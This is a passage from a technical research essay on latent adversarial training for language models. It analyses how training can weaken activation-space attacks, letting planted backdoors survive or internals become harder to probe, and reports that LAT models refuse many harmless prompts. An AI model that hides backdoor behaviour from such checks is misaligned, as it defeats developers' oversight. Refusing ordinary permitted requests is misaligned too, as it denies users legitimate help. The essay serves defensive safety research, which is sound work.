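| Threshold raised to 12 | 12 | 10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The full trigger originally exceeds the threshold by a factor of 3.3. The stretch leaves that factor unchanged, while raising the threshold to 7 reduces it to 1.4. To remove the backdoor, training would have to raise the threshold past 10, but with ε = 6, raising it much beyond 6 does little to reduce the loss.

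A commenter on Jermyn's post proposing LAT described a version of this problem. Suppose one activation is very large when the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048 and very small otherwise. An adversary that can make only small changes to each activation can't make this one large directly. It would have to find small changes to many earlier activations that together make it large, which might be as hard as factoring the number.

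Language models seem to respond to perturbations in roughly this stepwise way. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved activations gradually from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed within a region but changed quickly at its boundary. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, call such regions basins, because later layers tend to pull disturbed activations back towards those that natural text produces. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two basins along the refusal direction, one for activations from refusals and the other for activations from compliant answers. Pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If harmful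 compliance also begins at the edge of a basin, LAT can reach a low loss by moving that edge slightly beyond ε.

The distance to the edge depends heavily on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at layer 2 towards many directions without changing their length. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the network changed by more than a set amount. When they measured the effect on the model's output probabilities instead, sensitivity differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70. A single radius can therefore be far too large for some directions and far too small for others.

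They also tested mixtures of directions. If only the L2 length of a push mattered, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would take effect at the same length as either direction alone. For a wealth direction and a gender direction in Gemma-2-9B, their fitted curve implies the mixture has to be about 6% longer. So a ball describes the flat region fairly well when two directions are equally sensitive, but large differences in sensitivity between directions are a much bigger problem for that description.

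Both papers study ordinary models. Repeating their measurements before and after LAT could show whether, and how far, training moved the boundaries.

### Dormant directions

Perturbations can also change the output along directions that ordinary inputs never use. Activation patching copies part of a network's activation from one prompt into its run on another to find out what that part does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can produce the expected answer through a route the network doesn't normally use. They call a direction causally disconnected if no change along it affects the output, and dormant if it has almost no effect at the values ordinary inputs produce but can change the output at other values.

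Their smallest example turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is x. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0) leaves the third value unchanged, but the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. The patch has only used a difference in the disconnected value to activate the dormant one, but the result makes the patched direction look as if it stores x.

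Desensitisation can be useless when LAT is applied to this network. An adversary that wants to lower the output perturbs the activations along (0, −2, −1), so 80% of the perturbation's squared length is in the dormant value. A perturbation of length 1 in this direction lowers the output by √5, or about 2.24. If training sets the weight on the dormant value to zero, a perturbation of length 1 can lower the output by only 1. This weakens the attack by more than half, but the network still outputs x for every x.

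Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Patching along an optimised direction inside the layer 8 feed-forward network reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but patching the network's entire hidden activation didn't reduce it. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

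In the residual stream, an optimised patch kept nearly all its effect after the same removal, and they argue that patches there are less prone to the problem. This is less reassuring for LAT, even though LAT usually attacks the residual stream, because a LAT adversary can add a dormant direction directly. A patch needs the disconnected part to reach such a direction, since it can move an activation only by the difference between two natural activations.

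Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third value in the small example also fails the proposed test, although it plainly carries the signal. Removing the part of that direction that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of its effect, so a patch from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Real activations cover only part of the available space, and there is no reason to expect that part to exclude the directions that later weights ignore.

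Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patches in the feed-forward network changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components share the signal, so one component can be important even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

How often an optimiser uses dormant pathways matters more for LAT than the label. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then used gradient descent to search for directions that changed the answer when patched. When the planted pathways left a visible trace in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successful patches on a task of choosing "he" or "she" worked mainly through those pathways. PGD also follows gradients towards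 whatever changes the output, so a LAT adversary probably has the same tendency.

Such pathways seem much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only after Liu and Chen excluded the directions the model actually uses from the search. Their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range.

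Keeping perturbed activations close to natural ones wouldn't reliably solve the problem. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations than other successful patches. Unusual activity in later layers distinguished them from the others.

Dormant directions may still be worth attacking in LAT, because a backdoor's direction is dormant on the training data, where the trigger never appears. Desensitising a direction that only an unforeseen trigger uses may be the most valuable thing LAT does, but desensitising one that no input will ever use achieves nothing. We can't distinguish the two cases using training prompts.

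A perturbation that does no harm in the training prompts may still do harm in other contexts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network in which an intervention switches on a normally silent unit. The network then gives the intended answer when a separate context signal is below 0.75 and a different answer when it is above. Without the intervention, a context signal below 1 wouldn't cause that change.

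### Behaviour that moves elsewhere

Moving a behaviour to another direction at the attacked layer doesn't by itself protect it, because the ball allows perturbations in every direction. The move helps only if the new direction requires a larger perturbation or the adversary doesn't search every direction. For example, LAT variants that always attack along the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts would miss a behaviour that had moved to another direction.

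Unperturbed token positions give the model a clearer way to evade the attack. Suppose the adversary perturbs only the prompt's tokens, and only at layer 8. In the first seven layers, attention can copy information about a trigger from the prompt to the tokens of the response. The attack doesn't change that copy, so a backdoor that relied on it would be hard for the adversary to activate. Sheshadri and colleagues also attacked the prompt's embeddings in their jailbreak runs, which largely prevents this evasion because the copied information starts there.

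Training can rebuild a behaviour in a new place. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it from every layer and token position, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They repeated this ten times, each time also removing all the directions found earlier. When they then removed all ten directions from the resulting Llama-3-8B model, only 1% of harmful requests succeeded. In a comparison run, they removed only the latest direction in each round of training, and 97% succeeded when they removed all ten from the final model.

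The later directions in the main run were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that refusal by then depended on nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for single directions can't capture.

In that experiment, the loss rewarded refusal at every step, which pushed training to rebuild it. LAT does not reward a backdoor in this way, because the training data never contain the trigger. The backdoor can survive because nothing removes it, but it would move elsewhere only if moving happened to be an easy way to lower the loss under attack. A stretch or a higher threshold seems likelier, though no experiment has compared these outcomes directly.

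### What LAT did to refusal in Llama 2

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of the standard Llama-2-7b-chat with those of two fine-tuned versions, one trained with attacks on the token embeddings and the other with attacks on the residual stream at layer 4. Both were trained with Casper and colleagues' published code.

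They ran each model on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the difference in activations at the last token. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to split these differences into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. In the LAT model, the first component explained 54% and the second 20%. The corresponding figures were 49% and 5% in the standard model, and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model.

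For each model, they also took the average difference at layer 14 as its refusal direction. They removed that direction from the residual stream at every layer and token position, then counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They repeated the test with directions taken from other models. The table gives the percentage of requests refused after each removal.

| Model | Its own direction removed | Standard model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
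|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more robust to directions from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The evidence for greater vulnerability is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the LAT and standard models under their own directions overlap (13.7 to 20.1 and 16.9 to 23.9). More importantly, testing the three models under their own directions uses a different attack on each.

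The embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of requests with its own direction removed but only 13.7% with the LAT model's direction removed, so its own direction was a poor attack. With the same direction removed from all three models, the LAT model refused most often, although its lead over the embedding-trained model was within the margin of error. The LAT model's direction was the most damaging for every model tested on it.

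A forum post about the same experiments, dated 6 January 2025 on GreaterWrong's *adversarial training* page, reports the same refusal rates. Its summary describes refusal in the LAT model as more distributed across several components, but its later discussion describes it as more concentrated in the first two, which is also the paper's conclusion. The post calls the LAT model the most robust of the three under a shared direction, whereas the paper says the improvement is not definitive and emphasizes the vulnerability more.

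These results fit concentration best. They don't fit a move to another layer, because layer 14 remained the most effective place to extract and remove the direction in all three models. The LAT model did produce unusually many invalid responses when the researchers removed directions at layers 2 to 4, but they confirmed in the comments on the post that every response was invalid at layers 2 and 3. The intervention had therefore broken the model, so these responses aren't evidence of where refusal was.

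LAT seems to have made a direction that already mattered easier to extract, perhaps while rotating it somewhat. Removing the LAT model's refusal direction from the standard model cut the standard model's refusals to 10.8%, about half the rate after removing the standard model's own direction. If LAT had moved refusal to a direction that the standard model doesn't use, this should have had little effect. The LAT model also still depended on a single direction, since removing one stopped most of its refusals.

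Stretching could produce the same concentration. If LAT lengthened the activation differences by a factor of about 1.4 along the first component and 2.7 along the second, and left the other components unchanged, the standard model's shares would become the LAT model's. Shrinking the other components would have the same effect on the shares. Absolute lengths would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports only percentages.

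Ordinary fine-tuning is another possible cause. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests using three common non-adversarial methods. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, linked concentrated refusal in a small OLMo 2 model to training refusals that begin in similar ways, and found that more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions. A comparison run with ε = 0 would have helped show whether the perturbations caused the concentration.

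Removing a direction is also an imperfect test. An appendix to *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) shows that the refusal component of harmless prompts isn't near zero in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Setting the component to zero therefore may not make a harmful prompt's activations resemble those of a harmless one, and may produce activations unlike any the model normally has. If the same is true of Llama 2, some of the differences between models may reflect how well each tolerates unusual activations.

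### When desensitisation is the right repair

There is a strong case that desensitisation is what LAT should produce. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) compares the adversary to intrusive thoughts because it makes the model think of something bad, such as hurting people, even when the prompt is harmless. Training teaches the model not to act on the thought. A model that has learned this will respond less to movement along the direction that represents hurting people. On this view, it is a mistake to treat lower sensitivity as cheating the objective.

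A weaker response in later layers is right when real failures move activations along the desensitised direction, earlier layers don't compensate, and the weaker response extends at least as far as real failures move the activation. The model must also have another way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the two-number network, suppose the later part's refusal score is the first entry minus 1.5 and doesn't use the second entry. The harmful request at (4, 3) scores 2.5, and an adversary with ε = 2 can lower that only to 0.5. The jailbreak moves the activation to (1.76, 4.68), which scores 0.26, so the model refuses it. The model answers the harmless request at (1, 3), which scores −0.5.

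This repair works because the first entry still separates the two requests. But their activations are only 3 apart, so an adversary with a radius above 3 can turn the harmful request's activation into exactly the harmless one's. The later part would then have to both refuse and answer when given the same activation. Training could fix this only by changing the early part, either to distinguish the requests in a better way or to enlarge the difference it already produces. A radius too large for the later layers to withstand therefore creates another incentive to inflate activations.

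Tests on real prompts suggest that LAT often makes models genuinely more robust, but also less helpful. Coalson and Hong ran six jailbreak methods on five models. On average, the attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time on the original models and 2.1% after LAT. But the LAT models answered fewer of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Jailbreak success, original → LAT | Harmless prompts answered, original → LAT |
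|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% → 1.3% | 72% → 10% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% → 2.0% | 98% → 60% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% → 3.3% | 98% → 76% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% → 3.2% | 100% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 0.6% | 94% → 86% |

These changes are what one would expect if the models had become less sensitive to features that jailbreaks use and that also help distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Stretching the activations could not explain them, and neither could desensitisation along a direction that real inputs never use. Ordinary refusal training can also cause over-refusal, so the table doesn't show how much of it comes from the perturbations.

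Backdoor removal is further evidence of real repair. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They report that this greatly improved the removal of planted backdoors when the developer didn't know the trigger and had only a vague description of the bad response. A threshold raised to just above ε wouldn't have stopped those triggers if they moved the activation further than that, but training seems to have gone far enough in these experiments.

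### Pressure towards unreadable internals

LAT might also lower the loss by making harmful mechanisms harder for the adversary to find. Jermyn himself raised the possibility that a model's computations could be in some sense encrypted, so that changing its activations wouldn't reliably control its output. He thought this unlikely in models that aren't trying to deceive anyone, since researchers have found understandable concepts in many networks. For deceptive models, the only hope he saw was to make the model safe before it learned to deceive.

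In a comment on the post, Jozdien asked why the training wouldn't push even a non-deceptive model towards more encrypted internals, since that would be another way to withstand the attack. Casper replied that in general it shouldn't, because a model could bring this about only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, and steering one's own training this way, known as gradient hacking, is very difficult. He added that most formal accounts of learning treat a model's internals as the medium for computation rather than as part of the problem being solved.

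I think Jozdien's worry still holds, although Casper's reply is convincing for models that deliberately hide their computations. The LAT loss depends directly on internal activations, because the adversary perturbs them. Gradient descent will favour any nearby change to the weights that lowers this loss, such as one that inflates the activations, whether or not the model has any information about its own activations.

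In another reply, a commenter agreed that the training pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that it would find real robustness more easily than encryption. Jozdien answered that "encrypted" might mean only slightly beyond what the adversary can identify, which is much easier to achieve than real encryption. Since PGD searches in LAT are often short, training may only have to hide the mechanism from a fairly weak search.

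## Definitions of the radius that resist rescaling

As explained earlier, a latent bound keeps its meaning only if each allowed perturbation δ becomes Aδ whenever training turns the activations h into Ah. Most alternatives to the fixed ball allow an ellipsoid of perturbations,

δᵀM⁻¹δ ≤ ε²,

where the matrix M sets how far the adversary can push in each direction. If M is the identity matrix, this is the usual ball of radius ε, which meets the condition only for rotations and reflections. Substituting Aδ for δ shows that M must become AMAᵀ. Other bounds calculate M from the network's own activations, and each of them meets the condition for a different class of changes.

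### Normalising before the perturbation

The problem appeared as soon as researchers tried adversarial training on text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the word embeddings of a recurrent network that classified reviews and other documents. They noticed that the network could make any bounded perturbation insignificant by learning very long embeddings, and called this a "pathological solution". To prevent it, they replaced each word's embedding vₖ with

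v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v).

Each coordinate has its own mean and variance, computed over the vocabulary with words weighted by how often they occur in the training examples. The adversary perturbs the normalized embedding v̄ₖ, and the network never reads the raw embedding vₖ directly. Multiplying all the embeddings by c, shifting them all by the same vector or rescaling single coordinates leaves v̄ₖ unchanged, so training gains nothing from these changes.

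After this step, each coordinate has variance 1, so ε can be compared with the size of the input. A film review of average length in their data has 239 words with 256 coordinates each, so its embedding has a norm of about √(239 × 256), or 247. The radius of 5.0 that worked well for them is 2% of that norm. For a 50-word review, it is 4.4% of the norm.

Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, removed this dependence on the length of the text. They normalised the embeddings in the same way on every pass and set the radius to α√D, where D is the total number of coordinates in the sentence. A normalised sentence typically has norm √D, so α is the size of the perturbation as a fraction of that norm. They used 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the language. Accuracy rose in all 27 languages, by about 0.25 percentage points on average.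 The baseline also had normalised embeddings, so the improvement came from the adversarial training.

Neither paper was about security. Miyato and colleagues say they no longer intend the method as a defence, because an attacker presumably can't reach the embeddings. They chose ε by its effect on held-out documents, so inflated embeddings would have reduced accuracy somewhat but wouldn't have misled them about the model's robustness.

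A network can still weaken the attack under this normalisation by storing the same feature many times. Suppose a feature takes the values 1 and −1 equally often. In one coordinate, the two values are 2 apart. If the network copies the feature into 100 coordinates, each coordinate still has variance 1, but the two values are 20 apart in L2 distance, and later layers can average the copies. An L2 adversary then needs ten times the radius to turn one value into the other. The drawback is that the copies use up coordinates that could hold other information.

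A network can also weaken a fixed-size perturbation by giving rare words large activations, because rare words contribute little to the variance used for normalisation. If a coordinate has one value for a word that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the text and another value for all other words, the rare word's normalised coordinate is about 100. The scale-invariant fine-tuning used for the language model DeBERTa might prevent this. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the adversary acts inside a normalisation layer. If that layer normalises each word's vector separately, no word's vector can be unusually long.

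Ten years after Miyato and colleagues' paper, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* still use fixed radii. One reason may be that adding a normalisation step to the residual stream of a finished language model would change its outputs. A developer can avoid this by normalising the activation, adding the perturbation and then undoing the normalisation:

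‖h‖ · (h/‖h‖ + δ) = h + ‖h‖δ.

The result is a perturbation whose limit is proportional to the activation's length.

### A radius relative to the activation

A relative radius ρ allows any perturbation δ of an activation h with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖h‖. Rotating the activations or enlarging them uniformly therefore gives no added protection against the attack. In the two-number network, the activation (4, 3) has length 5, so a radius of 2 corresponds to ρ = 0.4. If the activations grow tenfold, the radius becomes 20. This exceeds the refusal's margin, which is now 14, so the attack still succeeds.

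Some attacks on activations follow this rule without stating a radius. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) rescales its perturbation until the mean and standard deviation of its entries match those of the activation. A vector's squared length is its number of entries times the sum of the squared mean and the variance, so the perturbation is as long as the activation and ρ is 1. This attack is much stronger than those of Xhonneux and colleagues, who used 0.05 to 0.1 on embeddings.

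A relative radius doesn't prevent selective stretching, as the general proof showed, and it also lets training weaken the attack by shrinking a constant offset. Suppose an activation is the sum of an offset of length 100, the same for every input, and a perpendicular part of length 5 that carries the information. With ρ = 0.05, the adversary may push by about 5, enough to cancel the whole informative part. If training shrinks the offset to 10 and later layers add the missing constant back, the activation's length falls to 11.2. The permitted push falls to 0.56, about a ninth of its earlier size, although the informative part hasn't changed.

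Language models have large constant components, the massive activations described earlier. Shrinking them changes what each normalisation layer divides by, so later layers would have to compensate for that too. A developer can close this loophole by subtracting the average activation before measuring length, or by setting the radius as a fraction of the activations' typical distance from their average.

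The training code also has to treat the radius in one of two ways when it updates the weights. Take the one-dimensional network with f(x) = ax and g(h) = bh. At x = 1 the worst push is −ρa, and the output under attack is ab(1 − ρ), which depends only on the product ab. Most adversarial training code computes the push first and holds it constant during the weight update. The weights then change at the rates

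da/dt = ℓ′b and db/dt = ℓ′a(1 − ρ),

so a² − b² grows at the rate 2ℓ′ρab. The activations therefore still grow, even though growth no longer helps, because the next push is larger in proportion. If other data hold ab at 4, a grows as the square root of training time, which is faster than the cube root found for a fixed radius, because the attack never weakens. If the gradient also passes through the radius ρa, both rates contain the factor 1 − ρ and a² − b² stays constant. Under a relative radius with a constant push, then, longer activations after training aren't a sign of a weaker attack.

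Letting gradients pass through a vector's length can destabilize training. Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, perturbed the vectors that a language model uses to score next words. A word's score is wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is the word's vector and h represents the preceding text. The worst perturbation of length ε lowers the correct word's score by ε‖h‖. Their method holds the perturbation constant during the update. When they let the gradient pass through ε‖h‖, the training error diverged within a few epochs.

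They suggest that the gradient may force ‖h‖ to become large. The formula implies the opposite, since ε‖h‖ lowers the correct word's probability and its gradient should therefore shrink h. In either case, ‖h‖ is part of the perturbation's effect, not its bound. They recommend the bound α‖wᵢ‖, a fraction of the word vector's length. Their experience is therefore a reason for caution about gradients through lengths in general, but it doesn't test a relative radius on activations.

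A theorem in the same paper shows why a relative bound matters. If a word remains the top prediction under attack in some context, its vector must be more than ε away from every other word's vector. Wang and colleagues value this separation because well-separated vectors tend to generalise better. With a fixed ε, training could achieve it by lengthening all the vectors. With ε = α‖wᵢ‖, the required separation grows with the vectors' length, so they have to point in more varied directions or differ more in relative length.

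### The precedent in weight space

Research on flat minima went through a similar sequence. After Dinh and colleagues' objection to a fixed ball around a network's weights, later work replaced the ball with a neighbourhood that adapts to the weights' scale. In the relative bound that Zhu and colleagues use, a change Δθ to layer i must satisfy

‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε‖θᵢ‖.

If ε is below 1, this neighbourhood does not contain the network with layer i set to zero, however small the layer becomes, so Dinh and colleagues' construction no longer works.

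Zhu and colleagues used the bound to find the layer whose weights matter least for robustness. They then fine-tuned only that layer on ordinary images, which raised accuracy by around 1.5% while roughly preserving robustness.

A radius proportional to the layer's norm is also not fully immune to rescaling. In a network of rectifiers, one can multiply a single neuron's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. If the layer has thousands of neurons, its norm may barely change, so the neighbourhood doesn't adapt. Limiting each weight's change in proportion to its size handles this case, but then a weight of zero can't move. Bounds on activations present the same dilemma.

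### Scaling coordinates and whitening

A bound can also follow each coordinate separately. Casper and colleagues multiply the adversary's vector, entry by entry, by the standard deviations σᵢ of the activations in the current batch:

h + σ ⊙ δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the general form, M is a diagonal matrix with entries σᵢ². If training multiplies coordinate i by cᵢ, then σᵢ grows by the same factor and the attack keeps its strength. They also set a minimum α so that nearly constant coordinates receive some perturbation. (The printed formula applies this minimum to the scaled perturbation itself, which would rule out negative entries. Applying it to the σᵢ was presumably the intention.)

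The standard deviations σᵢ of individual coordinates are a poor guide to rescaling when a feature spreads across many coordinates. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1, and a direction v has equal weight on all of them. If the component along v also has variance 1, it accounts for 1/4,096 of each coordinate's variance. Stretching v tenfold raises every coordinate's variance to 1 + 99/4,096, or 1.024, so each σᵢ grows by only 1.2%. A radius set from the σᵢ therefore barely grows, and the adversary's reach along v, in the original units, falls to about a tenth. Low-rank adapters can produce this kind of stretch.

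Whitening solves this problem by accounting for correlations between coordinates. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The adversary chooses a vector z of length at most ε and adds Σ^½z to the activation. This is the general form with M = Σ, and the allowed perturbations satisfy δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε². The perturbation's component along any direction can be at most ε times the standard deviation of the activations in that direction.

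Now let training replace f(x) by A·f(x) and g(h) by g(A⁻¹h), for any invertible A. The covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, which is what the condition requires. For a perturbation Aδ in the new network,

(Aδ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

so the new network allows Aδ exactly when the old one allowed δ. The outputs also agree, because g(A⁻¹(Ah + Aδ)) = g(h + δ). The LAT loss is therefore identical for every invertible A, and no linear change of representation can lower it.

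Whitening also handles the feature copied into 100 coordinates. The copies vary together, so the standard deviation along their shared direction is 10, and the adversary can move activations ten times as far in that direction.

The proof assumes that the developer keeps updating the covariance matrix Σ during training, because rescaling gets around an ellipsoid calculated once at the start as easily as a fixed ball. The proof also assumes that Σ is invertible, which fails if the estimate comes from too little data. For example, if each token's activation has 4,096 coordinates, a batch of 1,000 tokens leaves at least 3,097 directions with an estimated variance of zero.

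### Directions that are silent in training

Whitening has a serious weakness against backdoors. The model described earlier produces a harmful output when the component along v exceeds 3. The trigger sets this component to 10, and ordinary prompts leave it near 0. If its standard deviation on the training data is 0.01, a whitened adversary with ε = 6 can push by only 0.06 along v. To reach the threshold, it would need ε = 300, which would also allow pushes of 300 standard deviations in every other direction.

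The obvious remedy, a minimum budget, is still sensitive to rescaling. For example, replacing Σ with Σ + τ²I introduces τ, which is a length in the activations' own units. The table shows what happens when training stretches v tenfold, raising the threshold from 3 to 30.

| Bound with ε = 6 | Largest push before the stretch (3 needed) | Largest push after the stretch (30 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball | 6 | 6 |
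| Whitening | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Whitening with τ = 1 | 6.00 | 6.03 |

With the minimum, the attack succeeds before the stretch and fails after it, as it does with the fixed ball. Setting the minimum τ to a fraction of the activations' average standard deviation makes it scale with the activations when they grow uniformly, but doesn't correct for a stretch along a silent direction.

A bound that depends only on training activations can't be immune to all invertible linear maps and also give the adversary a finite, non-zero budget along a direction v in which those activations have no component. Stretching v by c leaves every training activation unchanged, so the set of allowed perturbations also stays the same. But immunity requires the set to stretch by c along v. Both conditions can hold for every c only if the set's extent along v is zero or unlimited.

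Whitening may even create an incentive to suppress the noise that ordinary prompts produce along v. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that ε = 6 lets the adversary push by 3. An early layer could subtract a constant and set negative results to zero, which removes nearly all the noise but leaves most of the trigger's signal. This change isn't linear, so the immunity proof doesn't cover it. It reduces the adversary's maximum push along v to almost zero while the backdoor keeps working.

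Setting a finite budget in silent directions requires other information, such as different inputs, a frozen copy of the original model or the model's behaviour.

### Experiments with normalised and whitened bounds

Casper and colleagues compared their coordinate-scaled bound with an ordinary fixed radius on three tasks: classifying images with a ResNet-50, detecting descriptions of injuries with DeBERTa-v3-large, and generating text with Llama-2-7b-chat. They found no clear difference between the two bounds in the trade-off between performance on clean data and robustness to held-out attacks or planted backdoors. They pooled the runs from both bounds in their main results.

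These measurements used real inputs, so they show that the choice between the two bounds had no large effect on behaviour in those runs. But they are weak evidence about inflation, because each method ran with several values of ε and the comparison was between the best tradeoffs each achieved. If a fixed radius became too weak as activations grew, a run with a larger ε could have compensated. The clipping described earlier also applied to both versions, so even the fixed radius partly followed the activations' scale, and the scaled bound had an absolute minimum.

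The effect would also have had to be large to be noticeable. On the injury task, LAT's advantage over adversarial training on embeddings was only about 1% by the paper's summary measure, so a smaller difference between two versions of LAT could easily be hidden by the scatter in the results. Since scaling by coordinate barely changes when activations stretch along a direction spread across many coordinates, similar results from the two bounds don't show whether such stretching occurred. Activation covariances from before and after training would be much more informative.

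Sheshadri and colleagues tested full whitening when they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They estimated the covariance from passages of the books together with versions rewritten with generic names and details. This data partly avoids the problem of silent directions, because the features to be forgotten vary strongly between the two kinds of text. A developer who does not know the trigger has no comparable data for estimating the covariance.

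They report that the whitened version forgot less but had a better tradeoff with general ability. However, they introduced rank-64 adapters at the same time. The table gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on familiarity with Harry Potter (lower is better), measured with four ways of drawing the knowledge out. Each arrow points from an unlearning method's score without LAT to its score with LAT.

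| Measure | Ordinary L2 bound | Whitened bound and adapters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.456 → 0.439 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Prompts in Spanish | 0.038 → 0.012 | 0.043 → 0.035 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.066 → 0.034 | 0.052 → 0.050 |
| Summary of the books in the prompt | 0.116 → 0.039 | 0.130 → 0.119 |
| Excerpt from the books in the prompt | 0.032 → 0.028 | 0.095 → 0.083 |

The LAT models have almost the same MMLU score in both set-ups. The tradeoff looks better with whitening because the baseline's score fell from 0.456 to 0.432. The baseline has no adversary, so whitening can't have caused that fall, and the adapters are the likely reason.

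LAT also caused much less additional forgetting in the second set-up. With a summary in the prompt, LAT cut familiarity by two thirds under the ordinary bound and by 8% under the whitened one. Whitening may have weakened the attack, or the adapters may have limited how much the model could change in response. Two more runs, one with whitening alone and one with adapters alone, would separate these explanations.

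### Units from a frozen copy

A copy of the model from before LAT can supply units that training can't alter. The simplest method is to freeze the early part f, as discussed earlier for the low-rank defence in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. This fixes the units even in silent directions, but it also prevents training from improving f.

A less rigid method lets f change but penalises the distance between its activations and the frozen copy's. Sheshadri and colleagues used such a term when they combined LAT with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that makes a model forget dangerous knowledge by scrambling its activations on texts about the subject. On texts the model should still understand, the training loss includes

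1200 · ‖h_new − h_frozen‖²,

averaged over tokens. If activations of length 10 grow by 1%, each moves by 0.1 and the penalty is 12. Under the KL penalty in their jailbreak runs, an exact rescaling would cost nothing. The other part of the RMU loss pulls the scrambled activations towards a fixed vector of length 6.5, which also sets an absolute scale.

Their best results came from placing the adversary just before the layer where RMU controls the activations. To benefit from inflating its activations at the attacked point, the model would have had to shrink them again almost immediately, which is hard in a residual network. LAT still lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous cybersecurity knowledge from 28.4% with RMU alone to 24.4%, where guessing gives 25%. After brief retraining on two examples, accuracy on the biology questions recovered to 43.0%, compared with 50.3% for RMU alone.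 Scores on general tests fell by one to two percentage points. Since the model had little room to rescale its activations, the gains in unlearning probably reflect real changes in what it computes.

The penalty covers only directions that appear in the texts used to compute it. Stretching any other direction doesn't increase the penalty, so the model could still hide a backdoor's direction this way.

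A developer could also leave the activations free and convert the perturbations instead. The developer runs the same inputs through both models and fits the matrix B that best predicts the new activations from the frozen ones. The adversary then chooses δ within the original ball and adds Bδ to the new model's activations. If training has only replaced h by Ah, then B equals A and the attack keeps its original strength. The fit again needs extra data for silent directions, because it can't determine B where the inputs produce no variation. These extra inputs don't have to be training examples, since random strings, text in other languages or artificial triggers could all make more directions vary.

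### Bounds without a norm

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* uses an attack without any ε. Let r be the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, and let r̂ be the same direction with length 1. The attack moves each harmful prompt's component along r̂ to the harmless average μ:

h − r̂r̂ᵀh + r̂r̂ᵀμ.

The model then learns to refuse anyway. During training the method keeps recalculating r from fresh samples of prompts.

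The data determine the size of the push. Averaged over the harmful prompts, the push is exactly −r, where r is the gap between the two groups. If training replaces each activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible linear map, the gap becomes Ar and the average push becomes −Ar, so the average push transforms in the same way as the activations. For single prompts, this holds only when A is a rotation or a uniform rescaling. Using −r as the push for every prompt would make it hold for each prompt under any invertible A.

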